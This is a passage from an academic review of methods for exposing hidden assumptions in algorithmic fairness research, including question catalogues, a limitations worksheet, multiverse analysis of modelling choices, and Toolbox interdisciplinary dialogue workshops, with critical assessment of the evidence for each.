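Cooper's advice is hard to follow for an author who can't see their own assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue helps somewhat, because it goes through a prediction project in roughly the order in which someone would build it. They wrote it as a literature review, with bail and lending as the main examples, but an author can use it as a procedure by turning each entry into a question and answering it in writing.

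| Choice | Question for the author | Example of what an author might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Does the predicted outcome represent everything the decision is for? | A college that predicts only future grades ignores its other aims |
| Population | How did these people become subject to the decision? | A bail tool can treat defendants alike after police have arrested them unequally |
| Options | What else could the decision-maker do? | A court could pay for childcare so that a defendant can attend |
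| Alternatives | What would happen under the other decision? | A bail tool predicts crime if a defendant goes free and takes the result of detention as known |
| Data | Would accurate records still reflect an unjust society? | Even a perfect measure of crime depends on what the law defines as crime |
| Model | Would different variables change who ranks higher? | One applicant can outrank another on one set of variables and fall behind on a different set |
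| Evaluation | Can each decision be judged separately, by the same standard and at a single moment? | People may change their behaviour once they know how the system decides |
| Groups | Which characteristics define the groups? | A system can disadvantage black women without disadvantaging white women or black men |

People often use the word "bias" for two different complaints about data. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the records and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias is an objectionable feature of the world that accurate records would reproduce. Better data collection could fix statistical bias but not necessarily societal bias, so an author who writes only that "the data are biased" has not said which assumption is in doubt.

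Mitchell and colleagues also suggest acting on the answers by changing the prediction problem, for instance by adding less harmful options or estimating how much a refusal hurts different people. They defend mathematics on similar grounds, since writing a formula can force researchers to state their objective and what they treat as fixed.

They don't report testing the catalogue with readers. Its main weakness as a prompt is probably that it gives an author dozens of things to consider and no way to tell which of them would overturn the result. It therefore works best alongside Cooper's second proposal.

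### Three questions for non-technical users

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, offer a much shorter list. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should receive equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. Any two people differ in countless ways, so somebody has to decide which differences matter for the task at hand. They call the resulting measure a person's "worthiness", w. A treatment t is fair on their definition if

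t = s(w)

where s is a monotonic function, meaning one that never reverses direction as w increases. To apply the definition, an institution must answer three questions:

1. What makes two people equal for the purposes of this decision?
2. Which attributes, if any, should have protection?
3. How should treatment depend on worthiness?

Suppose a bank defines worthiness as the chance of repaying, and three applicants have chances of 90, 70 and 40 per cent. The bank could lend them $9,000, $7,000 and $4,000, lend $7,000 to each of the first two and nothing to the third, or lend all three the same sum. Each policy satisfies the definition, so the definition alone does not determine how much the bank should lend. It does help people locate a disagreement, because two managers may agree on everyone's chance of repaying and differ only about how loans should depend on it.

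The second question requires the bank to do more than delete ethnicity from the data, because ethnicity may have affected an applicant's education, which in turn affected income. Bothmann and colleagues propose treating people as they would deserve in a fictitious world where protected attributes have no causal effects. Somebody must then judge which of those effects society should take responsibility for, and they say this is a normative decision.

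Their first question also leads them to reject the fairness-accuracy trade-off. If worthiness depends on a person's real chance of repaying, a bank with an inaccurate model will mistake unequal people for equals and treat them unfairly. Fairness then requires predictions that are accurate about the people themselves, not ones that merely match faulty records.

Bothmann and colleagues say that users outside machine learning are already accustomed to answering these questions. This is believable for the first and third, since banks had lending criteria long before they had classifiers, but less so for the second, because few loan officers have had to decide which effects of ethnicity on income to disregard. The paper's experiments use COMPAS data to illustrate algorithms, so they cannot show whether a loan officer would understand the questions or answer them consistently.

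### A guided exercise for researchers

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) is the best-documented attempt to help researchers examine their own papers. It provides a set of activities and a worksheet on limitations, defined as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings. Limitations overlap heavily with implicit assumptions. A learning theorist interviewed for the paper defined a limitation this way: "when the assumptions are removed, your stuff doesn't work anymore".

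An author works through four steps, alone or with colleagues:

1. Spend about 15 minutes noting what might have limited the research. The prompts cover constraints outside the author's control, things that went wrong, and decisions, including ones that nobody discussed at the time. A list of nine decision points runs from the make-up of the research team to the choice of metrics.
2. Spend about 30 minutes entering each limitation in the worksheet, with its type and source. There are seven types. One of them, fidelity, concerns how well the formal problem matches the real problem that motivated it.
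3. Spend about 10 minutes on each limitation, writing down what the team could have done differently and the advantages and drawbacks of doing so. Then note what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected would need to know.
4. Spend about 25 minutes drafting a limitations section from these notes.

The exercise takes two hours for five limitations. One of the worksheet's sample entries, from fairness research, describes an imagined method that reduces unfairness but requires collecting and storing demographic information. The entry lists an alternative with weaker fairness guarantees and stronger privacy, and notes that the imagined method is unsuitable where collecting such information is impossible or illegal. In two or three sentences, the author states the premise about data collection and a condition under which the recommendation fails, which is close to what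 Cooper asks for.

Smith and colleagues developed the exercise with 30 researchers. They first interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers, who each applied a draft of the exercise to a paper they had already made public. They then interviewed six people from more social fields, such as psychology and research ethics, who might notice habits that machine-learning researchers take for granted. Finally, four more machine-learning researchers applied a nearly final version to unpublished papers without guidance and filled in a survey. Only three of the 26 people interviewed listed fairness among their areas of expertise, so the findings are mainly about machine-learning researchers in general.

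The interviews led to a useful change in the exercise's design. Participants fixed on the examples when it opened with the list of types, but thought more freely about why they had made their decisions when it opened with the sources of limitations. Even two researchers with more than five years in the field, who said they had no difficulty recognising limitations, defined them only as something like a lack of generalizability or robustness.

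All four survey participants agreed that the exercise had left them better prepared to write about the limitations of their research. This is weak evidence because they worked at the same institutions as the tool's designers or collaborated closely with people there, and nobody compared their drafts with drafts written without the tool. Participants could also feel better prepared without having found an important assumption. Smith and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated the tool's final version.

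More than half of the interview participants also raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected, and a worksheet doesn't remove that fear. One tried to disclose only a few limitations so as not to give reviewers "fuel", and another left out limitations with potentially harmful effects on society because other machine-learning papers didn't mention such things. Both already knew about the limitations they chose not to publish. The exercise includes the counterargument that reviewers may be more likely to reject a paper if they discover an undisclosed limitation. This is reasonable but may not persuade a researcher with a deadline.

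A few participants objected on principle to speculating about untested problems. One compared it to health warnings for pregnant women that lasted for decades without evidence and caused needless worry. Others wanted authors to make their "I don't knows" very explicit. As a compromise, the exercise has authors start with what they know and label any speculation.

Two features of the worksheet's design limit its use for normative assumptions. It asks authors to discuss possible societal harms in a separate statement, so they could complete the worksheet without asking whether the chosen metric captures what people are owed. Authors also normally use it while writing up, when the data and metric are already fixed. Several participants said they would have changed direction or made different decisions if they had thought through their work's limitations earlier.

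### Extracting assumptions from a whole literature

An author who examines the assumptions of only one paper may not notice those that the entire field shares. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) looked for shared assumptions across a large body of work. They study information systems, or how organisations use technology, and borrowed a method called problematization from management research. Researchers using this method identify and question the assumptions behind existing studies, whereas in an ordinary review they would look for gaps to fill.

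The researchers began with the titles of 9,392 papers published from 2017 to 2020 at four computer science conferences, and kept 166 about fairness. They added 114 by searching a database for papers in highly ranked outlets across all disciplines and then searching through citations. This makes 280 papers, although the paper's abstract gives 310. One senior researcher did most of the classification and settled unclear cases with two colleagues. They labelled 210 papers as technical, meaning that the paper treats fairness as something to express in mathematics or find in data, and 70 as social. They then went through the papers cluster by cluster, starting with the largest, and wrote down the assumptions typical of each.

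| Perspective | Assumption | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineering | Every problem has a technical solution |
| Technical | Equivalence | Different ideas of fairness are interchangeable |
| Technical | Translation | Mathematics can express a legal or moral idea without loss |
| Technical | Distributiveness | Every fairness problem is about how something is distributed |
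| Technical | Explicitness | Researchers can identify all the relevant prejudices in advance |
| Technical | Independence | A solution still works in a new context, at a later time or inside a larger system |
| Social | Black box | Technical methods are all much the same |
| Social | Bad actor | Either the technology or the people behind it are to blame |
| Social | Purity | Either the justice system or the algorithm is the proper standard of fairness |

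The last three rows are the most unusual, because critics of fairness research seldom examine their own premises this way. Dolata and colleagues found that socially oriented papers often attacked "the algorithm" in general, even though technical methods differ in ways that matter socially. For example, some methods need data on race or gender, while others require someone to write down society's prejudices. Dolata and colleagues also found legal scholars who rejected algorithmic support by comparing it with an idealised picture of the courts.

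The list is useful, but not every quoted paper needs the assumption it is meant to illustrate. Dolata and colleagues illustrate the engineering assumption with a paper that proposes four new metrics and reports that optimising them reduced unfairness in experiments. Those experiments could be sound even if many other fairness problems have no technical solution, so the paper doesn't need the assumption. The explicitness assumption has a better example, a paper that removes the effects of social bias by drawing a causal model of them. This method does fail if the researchers can't identify the biases.

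Dolata and colleagues say that a paper need not hold all the assumptions, and they name some exceptions, such as studies that model how fairness changes over time. An author can use their list to check a draft for these assumptions. They do not count how many papers hold each assumption, so the list cannot show how common any of them is. A different reader might also have grouped the papers differently.

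### Running every combination

Cooper's second proposal involves changing assumptions by hand, but a computer can vary modelling choices systematically. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed after many of their field's published findings failed to replicate. Two competent analysts can prepare the same data differently and reach different results, so a multiverse analysis carries out all the plausible preparations and reports the range of results.

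The procedure starts with a list of every decision in the project, including those made out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of income because everyone does. The researcher writes down the plausible options for each decision, then builds and scores a model for every combination. The researcher then estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from each decision, or from decisions acting together, and can look closely at the few that affect the scores most.

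Simson and colleagues demonstrated this on American census data by predicting which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They measured fairness by departure from equalized odds across racial groups. The score is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so 0 means equal rates and 1 is the worst possible result. They varied nine decisions:

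- whether the model could use race, sex, both or neither (4 options)
- which small racial groups to drop from the training data (5)
- whether to rescale numerical variables (2)
- how to group ages (4)
- how to group incomes (4)
- how to encode categories as numbers (2)
- which type of model to use (4)
- how to divide the data between training and testing (4)
- where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction (3)

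The options give 61,440 combinations, whose fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. These scores were only weakly related to how well the models predicted. The way of dividing the data explained 37.5 per cent of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31.3 per cent. One cut-off produced the least fair models under one way of dividing the data and the fairest, on average, under the other three. A researcher who changed only one decision at a time could easily miss this effect.

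In the second experiment, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated the models. They compared white people with everyone else combined or compared every racial group separately, kept or dropped small groups, and used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or American citizens. This gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.51 per cent of the models, the fairness score differed by at least 0.9 between two of the evaluations. One model of middling variability scored 0.638 on the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, on another.

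Combining groups can hide a gap. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 per cent of the insured people in the white group, 95 per cent in a second group and 65 per cent in a third, and the last two groups have equally many insured people. Together they average 80 per cent, so the gap between white people and everyone else is zero, even though the gap between the second and third groups is 30 percentage points. A company that wanted to look fair could report only the first comparison, a practice that Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

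These figures probably exaggerate how far reasonable researchers would disagree. Simson and colleagues call some of the options highly questionable, such as dropping minority groups from the evaluation, but included them because researchers use them in practice. Very small groups may also account for some of the spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the training data, and in a group that small one or two mistakes can move the error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A score of 0 can also mislead, because a model that predicts "no insurance" for everybody has identical error rates in every group. Simson and colleagues studied a single prediction task and do not claim that the same decisions will matter elsewhere. Still, their result shows that a fairness score can be close to meaningless unless researchers explain how they calculated it.

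The method also needs less computation than it seems to. A random 1 per cent of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, and evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes very little computation. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of results. They warn against using the analysis to pick the combination with the best score, because that would be a form of the fairness hacking that the analysis is meant to guard against.

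A multiverse analysis cannot vary a choice that nobody has noticed. Simson and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on identifying the relevant decisions, and that their own list is far from complete. All 61,440 of their models predicted the same outcome for the same low-income population, and every score used equalized odds with race as the protected attribute. These fixed choices could matter more than those the analysis varied, such as how to group ages.

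An author could use Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue to lengthen the list. Some of the choices it suggests, such as a different fairness metric or different protected groups, could be added to the grid, but others would not fit there. If a bank's researchers assume that the only options are to grant a loan or refuse it, they can run every combination of data, model and cut-off without discovering that many refused applicants could have repaid over a longer period.

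## Does structured dialogue between disciplines bring assumptions to light?

A colleague from another discipline might immediately ask the bank's researchers why they had never considered a longer loan, but putting several disciplines on one project doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask. In *Responding to unacknowledged disciplinary differences with the Toolbox dialogue method*, Hubbs, O'Rourke and Orzack describe a "Problem of Unacknowledged Differences". Collaborators often don't know how their approaches differ, so they struggle to combine what they know. Someone who does notice a difference may keep quiet for fear of looking like a troublemaker.

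The Toolbox workshop uses a fixed procedure, a form of structured elicitation, to get collaborators from several disciplines to state their assumptions. They rate a set of statements about research and then debate them with a facilitator. The workshop has been evaluated with scientists, health teams and graduate students. There appears to be no published Toolbox workshop with a machine-learning or fairness team, so any lesson for fairness research is by analogy.

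### A seminar in Idaho

The method grew out of a graduate programme at the University of Idaho on conserving biodiversity in fragmented landscapes. Students from the biological, physical and social sciences had to work on their doctorates in mixed teams, and a few of them concluded that philosophy could help with the difficulties this caused. In 2005 the ecologist Sanford Eigenbrode and the philosopher Michael O'Rourke taught a seminar on the subject, which produced the first version of the Toolbox. The project moved to Michigan State University in 2012 and became the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative in 2015. Hubbs and colleagues report that more than 370 teams have taken part.

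*Philosophical intervention and cross-disciplinary science* (O'Rourke and Crowley, 2012) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind structured dialogue. Scientific training leaves people with assumptions about what counts as evidence or a proper research question, and they seldom have to explain these to colleagues with the same training. In one workshop, an economist described forming hypotheses from intuition and then testing them with quantitative methods, and an ecologist objected that the intuitive part was "not research". In another, with biophysical and computational scientists, a participant remarked that the meaning of "diversity" depended on who was speaking. Others immediately added "replication", "representation" and "model" to the list, and fairness researchers could add "bias".

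However, a person's discipline is only a rough guide to their assumptions. Robinson, Gonnerman and O'Rourke (2019) compared the Toolbox ratings of physical scientists, life scientists, and social and behavioural scientists. They found differences on six prompts and possible differences on several more. A team therefore can't identify its disagreements from its members' disciplines alone, which is a reason to discuss them. The findings also suggest that some disagreements that look disciplinary are between individuals.

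### How a workshop runs

The standard questionnaire has 34 statements, or prompts, in six sections: motivation, methodology, confirmation, reality, values and reductionism (whether scientists must explain things by breaking them into more basic parts). Each section opens with a core question, which in the values section is "Do values negatively influence scientific research?" One prompt in that section is "Value-neutral scientific research is possible". Other prompts include "Scientific research must be hypothesis driven" and "Knowledge generated by research is valuable even if it has no application".

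Participants first rate each prompt alone on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement, or answer "I don't know" or "not applicable". Pennock and O'Rourke (2017), in *Developing a Scientific Virtue-Based Approach to Science Ethics Training*, explain that this gives people time to examine their own views before they hear anyone else's. The scores also help start the discussion. Participants were reluctant to engage with the open-ended questions in an earlier version of the Toolbox. With ratings, they usually begin by comparing numbers, and someone who gave a 5 wants to know why a colleague gave a 2.

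The discussion lasts 60 to 90 minutes. The group can start with any prompt and skip others, while the facilitator makes sure each section gets some attention. Many prompts contain vague words, such as "advocacy" or "uncertainty", which the facilitator deliberately leaves undefined. O'Rourke and Crowley found that when they supplied a definition, participants adopted it and missed the chance to discover that they had been using the word differently.

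After the discussion, participants rate the prompts again. In the longer format, which takes three to four hours, they then do a joint exercise such as drawing a map of the project's main concepts. The organisers may send the team a report with a transcript and both sets of ratings.

A group that divides 90 minutes equally among all six sections has only 15 minutes for each, or less than three minutes per prompt. Pennock and O'Rourke, who adapted the method to teach research ethics, recommend about 30 minutes of open discussion for a single section, followed by a period in which the facilitator takes a more active part. A group that cares mainly about one topic would probably do better with a shorter questionnaire.

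### What a fairness version might contain

The Toolbox's designers have rewritten the prompts for health teams and for research ethics. In *Ethics, One Health approaches, and SDGs*, Keyel and Nickel propose a preliminary version for One Health, a field that considers human, animal and environmental health together. A version for fairness research would be a similar adaptation. The prompts below are an invented, untested example for a university team studying the bank's loan decisions.

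| Illustrative prompt | Disagreement it might expose |
|---|---|
| Past repayment records are a good guide to who would repay | Whether the records reflect people's real reliability or past discrimination |
| A lender is fair if it makes equally few mistakes about each group | Whether equal error rates are enough, and which mistakes count |
| Collecting extra data about a disadvantaged group is justified if it makes decisions fairer | Whether greater accuracy can justify more surveillance |
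| Researchers should leave the purpose of a lending system to the lender | Whether the system's goal is part of the fairness problem |
| The members of this team have similar views about what fair lending requires | Whether the team only appears to agree |

The word "mistakes" is deliberately ambiguous. A computer scientist might take it to cover both kinds of error, while a lawyer might think only of wrongful refusals. The two could give the prompt the same rating and find out a few minutes later that they had interpreted it differently.

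The last prompt is adapted from one that closes each section of the standard questionnaire. Suppose a computer scientist, a statistician, a lawyer and a sociologist rate the prompt about repayment records 5, 4, 2 and 1, yet all four agree that the team has similar views. After the discussion, their ratings are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and none of them still thinks the team agrees. They still disagree about the records, but they now know this before choosing a fairness metric.

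These prompts would suit researchers better than borrowers or loan officers. *Toolbox approach*, a guide from td-net, a Swiss network for research that involves people outside universities, advises against using the original prompts in groups that include such people because the prompts deal with issues familiar mainly to researchers. If people affected by a lending system joined the discussion, someone would have to write prompts about refusals and paperwork as they experience them.

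### What the workshops change

O'Rourke and Crowley surveyed 278 participants after their early workshops, and 53 per cent had replied by August 2011. Of those who replied, 83 per cent had found the workshop useful and 77 per cent called it an entirely positive contribution to their professional development. The 83 per cent is about 122 people, or 44 per cent of all participants. People who are indifferent to a workshop have less reason to return a survey about it, though those who didn't reply may have liked it just as much.

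In 2017, the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative commissioned an external evaluation with more specific questions. Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley (2021), in *Improving Philosophical Dialogue Interventions to Better Resolve Problematic Value Pluralism*, report that 83 per cent of respondents felt better able to identify their own "research worldviews", and 75 per cent felt better able to identify other people's. ("Worldview" is broader here than in fairness research, and covers all of a person's basic assumptions about research.) Both figures are self-reported, so they don't measure whether participants identified any worldviews correctly.

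The ratings provide a better test. Robinson and Gonnerman compared answers from before and after the discussion in 20 workshops with interdisciplinary science teams. They reported that participants gave fewer "I don't know" answers afterwards, which suggests that they had formed views on questions they hadn't previously considered. Participants also became more accurate in judging whether their team had similar views. This second result is more important for hidden assumptions because it concerns whether people were right about their colleagues, not just whether they felt they were.

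Both results have other possible explanations. A participant who has just spent 90 minutes on a subject may be embarrassed to answer "I don't know". Accuracy can improve because people learn how they differ, as in the invented lending team, or because the discussion brings their views closer together, so that a mistaken belief in agreement becomes true.

The analysis also lacked a comparison group, such as teams that had spent the same time on an ordinary project meeting. O'Rourke and Crowley raise this problem when they ask why talking about philosophy should help a team more than talking about baseball. They answer that only a philosophical conversation shows collaborators one another's basic commitments as researchers. That is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing the two kinds of conversation.

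The evidence from health teams has the same weakness. Schnapp, Rotschy and colleagues (2012), in *How to talk to strangers*, tried an adapted questionnaire with translational medicine teams, which bring together several disciplines and professions to turn research into treatment. They found that 35 per cent of answers changed substantially between the start and end of the workshop, and they attribute this to the workshop. Some of it surely was. But the prompts are ambiguous by design, so a person who answered them twice without any discussion might also change some ratings. Someone can also change a rating after noticing an assumption, after coming to understand a word differently or after deferring to a senior colleague, and the total doesn't separate these. (Schnapp and colleagues also report that 85 per cent of participants became more aware of their teammates' knowledge, opinions or approach,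 but that figure comes from earlier workshops with scientists and engineers.)

Hall, Piso and colleagues (2018) used a control group in *Evaluating a dialogue-based approach to teaching about values and policy*. They studied environmental science graduate students in five classes at two American universities, and scored the students' spoken answers to questions about environmental problems before and after the course. The scores were based on whether students could identify the values involved, work out how those values should affect the treatment of interested groups, and consider the trade-offs between decisions. The researchers concluded that the course improved both awareness of values and reasoning about them.

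This is the best design among the Toolbox evaluations, because it measured what students could do and compared them with others who had not taken the course. But it was a quasi-experiment, meaning students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The Toolbox discussion was only the final part of a course of three or six hours that also included lectures, readings, case studies and sometimes role play. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the discussion alone.

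### A year of discussions about values

Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, tested a much longer series of discussions that did not use the Toolbox. They recruited 15 science faculty members at one American university, and 14 completed the study. Participants met ten times over an academic year, for 90 minutes each time. They read about a topic in advance, such as the choice of statistical methods or whether scientists should campaign for policies, then discussed the value judgements involved.

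The researchers interviewed each participant before and after the programme about stories that contained six ethical dilemmas. They counted every value a participant mentioned, such as fairness to a student or the accuracy of published data. They also counted distinct values, leaving out repetitions within the same dilemma.

| Dilemma | All values, before → after | Distinct values, before → after |
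|---|---|---|
| An experiment deceives its participants | 67 → 92 | 60 → 75 |
| Two groups disagree about which data to publish | 73 → 107 | 58 → 83 |
| A professor takes back a promise of first authorship | 36 → 42 | 32 → 36 |
| A professor reviews a project similar to their own | 48 → 74 | 45 → 66 |
| A student uses someone else's unpublished data | 33 → 68 | 33 → 57 |
| A department shortlists three men and leaves out a woman | 51 → 60 | 42 → 43 |
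| **Total** | **308 → 443** | **270 → 360** |

Participants mentioned 44 per cent more values after the programme, and 33 per cent more distinct values, although the interviews were hardly any longer. Nearly all of the increase was in ethical values. But on the hiring dilemma, the one closest to fairness research, the 14 participants together mentioned only one more distinct value than before.

Garcia and colleagues also sorted participants' reasons into three types: personal gain, following rules, and doing what is right for its own sake. Participants gave more reasons after the programme, but the proportions of the three types barely changed. The researchers suspect that their measure was too crude to detect an improvement in reasoning. Participants may instead have learned to notice more considerations without learning to weigh them differently.

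The increase in values mentioned is also less certain than its p-value of 0.007 suggests. Garcia and colleagues added up the values that all 14 participants mentioned for each dilemma and ran the test on the six pairs of totals. The result shows that the increase was fairly consistent across dilemmas, but not that it was consistent across people. A few participants who had become much more forthcoming could have produced most of it. The study had no control group. Participants heard the same stories twice and knew the project was about ethics in science, so some may have mentioned more values because they knew what interested the interviewer.

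Even so, counting what people notice in a concrete case is a closer test of whether assumptions come to light than asking whether they enjoyed a workshop. In a similar test, fairness researchers could read a short paper and list the premises its conclusion needs, once before a discussion and once after. Using their own papers would be better still, because it is harder to notice one's own choice of metric than a professor's broken promise in a story.

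### Knowing about a disagreement and settling it

Laursen and colleagues argue that dialogue is much better at detecting differences in values than at helping a team arrive at values it can act on together. All three have practised the Toolbox method, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

One of their examples concerns a team that models climate policy and has to decide how much future costs matter compared with present ones. The usual tool is a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate of r, a cost of C dollars that falls due in t years counts today as

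C / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a cost of $100 in 20 years counts as about $38 today, compared with about $82 at 1 per cent. A modeller concerned mainly with people alive now might favour the higher rate, and one who gives more weight to future generations might favour the lower. A good discussion could bring out this difference within minutes, but the team would still have to choose a rate. Running the model at both rates might not help, because a sponsor may want a single answer or one of the modellers may consider the higher rate morally wrong.

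The lending team would face the same difficulty after learning that its members disagree about the repayment records. Laursen and colleagues list five ways a team can proceed. The examples are invented.

| Strategy | What the lending team might do |
|---|---|
| Give up | The members stop collaborating and publish separately |
| Dodge the problem | They study a different question, on which their views don't conflict |
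| Select some members' values | They adopt equal opportunity, and supporters of demographic parity give way |
| Compromise | They adopt equal opportunity but also set a minimum approval rate for each group |
| Integrate | They agree on a new aim that grows out of both positions, such as helping more Group B applicants become able to repay |

To act on its chosen values, a team has to put them into words, record them, follow them and later check whether they are working. Dialogue can help with the wording and the checking. It helps little with recording, since people forget what they said, or with following the values, which takes months of ordinary work. The joint exercise at the end of a Toolbox workshop is meant to start this process, but Laursen and colleagues say it usually lasts about ten minutes and produces a brainstorm on a flip chart.

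There is little evidence on coordination. Members of the initiative have found moments in workshop transcripts where participants combined their ideas, but nobody has established whether any of those moments involved values. In the 2017 evaluation, 64 per cent of respondents agreed that the workshop had improved collaboration in their group, while 83 per cent felt better able to identify their own assumptions. In interviews, some asked for further tools for dealing with the differences they had found.

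Laursen and colleagues recommend prompts about concrete actions, and written or visual methods such as diagrams of the team's arguments. They also want the dialogue to continue over time, and a philosopher who joins the team for a whole project could keep it going. A fairness team could combine a workshop with the written procedures that Cooper and others propose. Once the discussion shows that members disagree about the repayment records, the team could write down both assumptions and report whether its conclusion holds under each.

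None of the Toolbox evaluations compares the papers or decisions of teams that attended a workshop with those of teams that didn't. The initiative sends out its routine survey two weeks after the event, which is too soon to find out whether a project turned out differently. The teams that attend probably also differ from the average team, because many of them ask to take part. For example, the University of Michigan's institute for clinical and health research (MICHR) advertises its *Toolbox Dialogue Workshop* as a free service that teams can request. Collaborators who volunteer to discuss their assumptions may already be more willing than most to change them.

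### Who speaks and who writes the prompts

In the 2017 evaluation, 93 per cent of respondents said they felt free to present a different view, and 89 per cent called the conversation an open exchange. The few who did not report this matter because the method depends on hearing from people who disagree. One respondent wanted facilitators to "restrain the more obnoxious [participants] from dominating discussions". Laursen and colleagues accept that facilitators should step in more firmly. Light facilitation keeps the conversation focused on the team, but it also leaves the team's existing hierarchy in place.

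A series of workshops on AI ethics in medicine, which did not use the Toolbox, had a similar problem. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* reports that facilitators saw subordinates in one team speak less than their leader because of their organisation's hierarchy. In the online discussion of Hubbs and colleagues' article, Hubbs passed on Crowley's warning that a team can invite people into a discussion and still ignore them, and Laursen's point that people may silence themselves when they expect a hostile reception.

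A whole discipline can dominate in the same way. If a fairness team has five computer scientists and one sociologist, the sociologist may have to defend the same objection five times, while the computer scientists treat their shared assumptions as common sense. A facilitator could reduce this pressure by showing the spread of anonymous ratings before anyone speaks and asking people at both ends of the scale how they understood the prompt.

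Toolbox facilitators often design prompts with a team's leaders, so the prompts may miss junior members' concerns. Hall and colleagues had students write their own prompts, which a fairness team could also do. But ratings reveal an assumption most easily when people disagree about it. If nobody on the lending team has thought of offering longer loans, a workshop can miss that option, just as a multiverse analysis can.

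## What can philosophers and social scientists contribute as reviewers and collaborators?

A philosopher or social scientist from outside the lending team may notice an assumption that all its members share. How useful this is depends partly on when the outsider joins the project. Someone who first sees the project as a finished paper can criticise the choice of data but can no longer change it.

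### Concepts and arguments

In *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, the computer scientist Deng and the philosopher Varzi (2019) use ideas from the philosophy of science to examine fairness research. They start from the premise that fairness, like usefulness, depends on context. A chair, for example, is more useful as the last free seat at a dinner table than in an empty room. They look for habits in machine learning that conflict with this premise.

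One such habit is abstraction. Programmers describe a component by its inputs and outputs, so that other people can use it without knowing how it works. This makes it easy to commit the portability error that Selbst and colleagues named. For example, someone could take a component that equalises false positive rates in hiring and reuse it in a court, where a false positive can send a harmless person to jail. Deng and Varzi want the component's description to include the moral reason for choosing that metric, so that the next user can check whether the reason still applies. They go too far when they call reusable components and context-sensitive fairness "mutually exclusive", because two lenders might have the same reason for using the same metric.

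Deng and Varzi's second topic is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. They use a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the data don't favour either statement, yet the two predict different colours for emeralds seen after it. Learning theorists usually prefer the simpler hypothesis in such cases, but Deng and Varzi argue that the simpler one may be unfair.

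One of their examples is a company that has discriminated against women for twenty years. They say that an algorithm trained on the company's records will adopt the simplest explanation, that women perform worse. But the records show whom the company hired, not how well anyone performed, so the mistake comes from the assumption that hiring measures performance, rather than from induction.

Their policing example fits the argument better. If police patrol wherever they made arrests before, they will make more arrests there. The records then fit the simple hypothesis that the area has more crime, but they also fit the hypothesis that the patrols produced the additional arrests.

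Their argument about measurement leads to a check that a fairness team could run in minutes, which is to renumber the ratings without changing their order and see whether the gap between groups changes. Many ratings are ordinal, meaning that the numbers give an order but not a distance. Suppose that managers grade staff as poor, fair, good or excellent, numbered 1 to 4. Two employees in Group A are both good, while one in Group B is poor and the other excellent. Group A averages 3 and Group B 2.5. If the company had numbered the same grades 1, 2, 3 and 6, Group B would have averaged 3.5 and come out ahead. Anyone who reports a gap in average ratings is therefore assuming something about the distances between grades.

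### Institutions and history

Social scientists can also say where a premise came from and who has disputed it. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critiques of technical approaches to fairness, published between 2015 and 2021 in fields such as law, anthropology and feminist studies, and sorts their criticisms into nine themes. Five overlap with the critiques described earlier: how researchers define fairness, which problems they choose, what abstraction leaves out, how they collect data and how little they consider long-term effects. The other four are racial classification, the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation, the absence of democratic participation, and "predatory inclusion" (bringing marginalised people into AI systems on terms that harm them).

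The history of insurance illustrates what this knowledge adds. In the 1970s, American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers setting prices by risk class. The industry answered that fairness was a complex technical matter. Weinberg, drawing on work by Ochigame, says this answer helped insurers evade regulation by moving the debate from whether companies should classify people by risk at all to whether their predictions were accurate.

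A researcher who treats calibration as sufficient for fairness relies on a similar premise. Given this history, an author can't assume that readers accept the premise, though it could be true even if the people promoting it stand to profit. The mathematics also predates the dispute over COMPAS by decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment testing proposed formulas for group fairness and found that some of them conflicted.

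Knowledge of institutions can also expose modelling assumptions. Green, one critic in the survey, argues that COMPAS favours locking people up because researchers have measured reoffending, but not many alternatives to punishment, in a form that suits machine learning. A researcher who knew only the dataset might never learn that those alternatives existed.

Weinberg included only works that presented themselves as critiques. The survey therefore helps readers find possible objections, but it is a poor guide to how common the faults are or how well technical researchers have answered the objections. Weinberg also examined the survey's funding, which came from a programme run by the US National Science Foundation and Amazon. The programme's call for proposals rested on the assumption that wider acceptance of AI would benefit society.

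### A shared set of questions

Computer scientists usually use "algorithm" to mean a precisely defined procedure, while many social scientists also include the people who design and use it. Two colleagues on a mixed team who disagree about whether an algorithm is fair may therefore be judging different things.

Mulligan and colleagues designed the Fairness Analytic, a tool to help researchers from different disciplines discuss the "values at play". Its questions fall under six dimensions: the theory behind an idea of fairness, its relationship to society, what counts as unfair, whom fairness protects, how to provide it, and the context. They applied the tool to the COMPAS dispute, and the table shows some of their answers in simplified form.

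| Question | Positions in the COMPAS dispute |
|---|---|
| What is fairness for? | Most participants could agree that it means treating people with dignity and giving them what they deserve |
| What should it deliver? | Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same risk for everyone, and ProPublica wanted similar error rates across groups |
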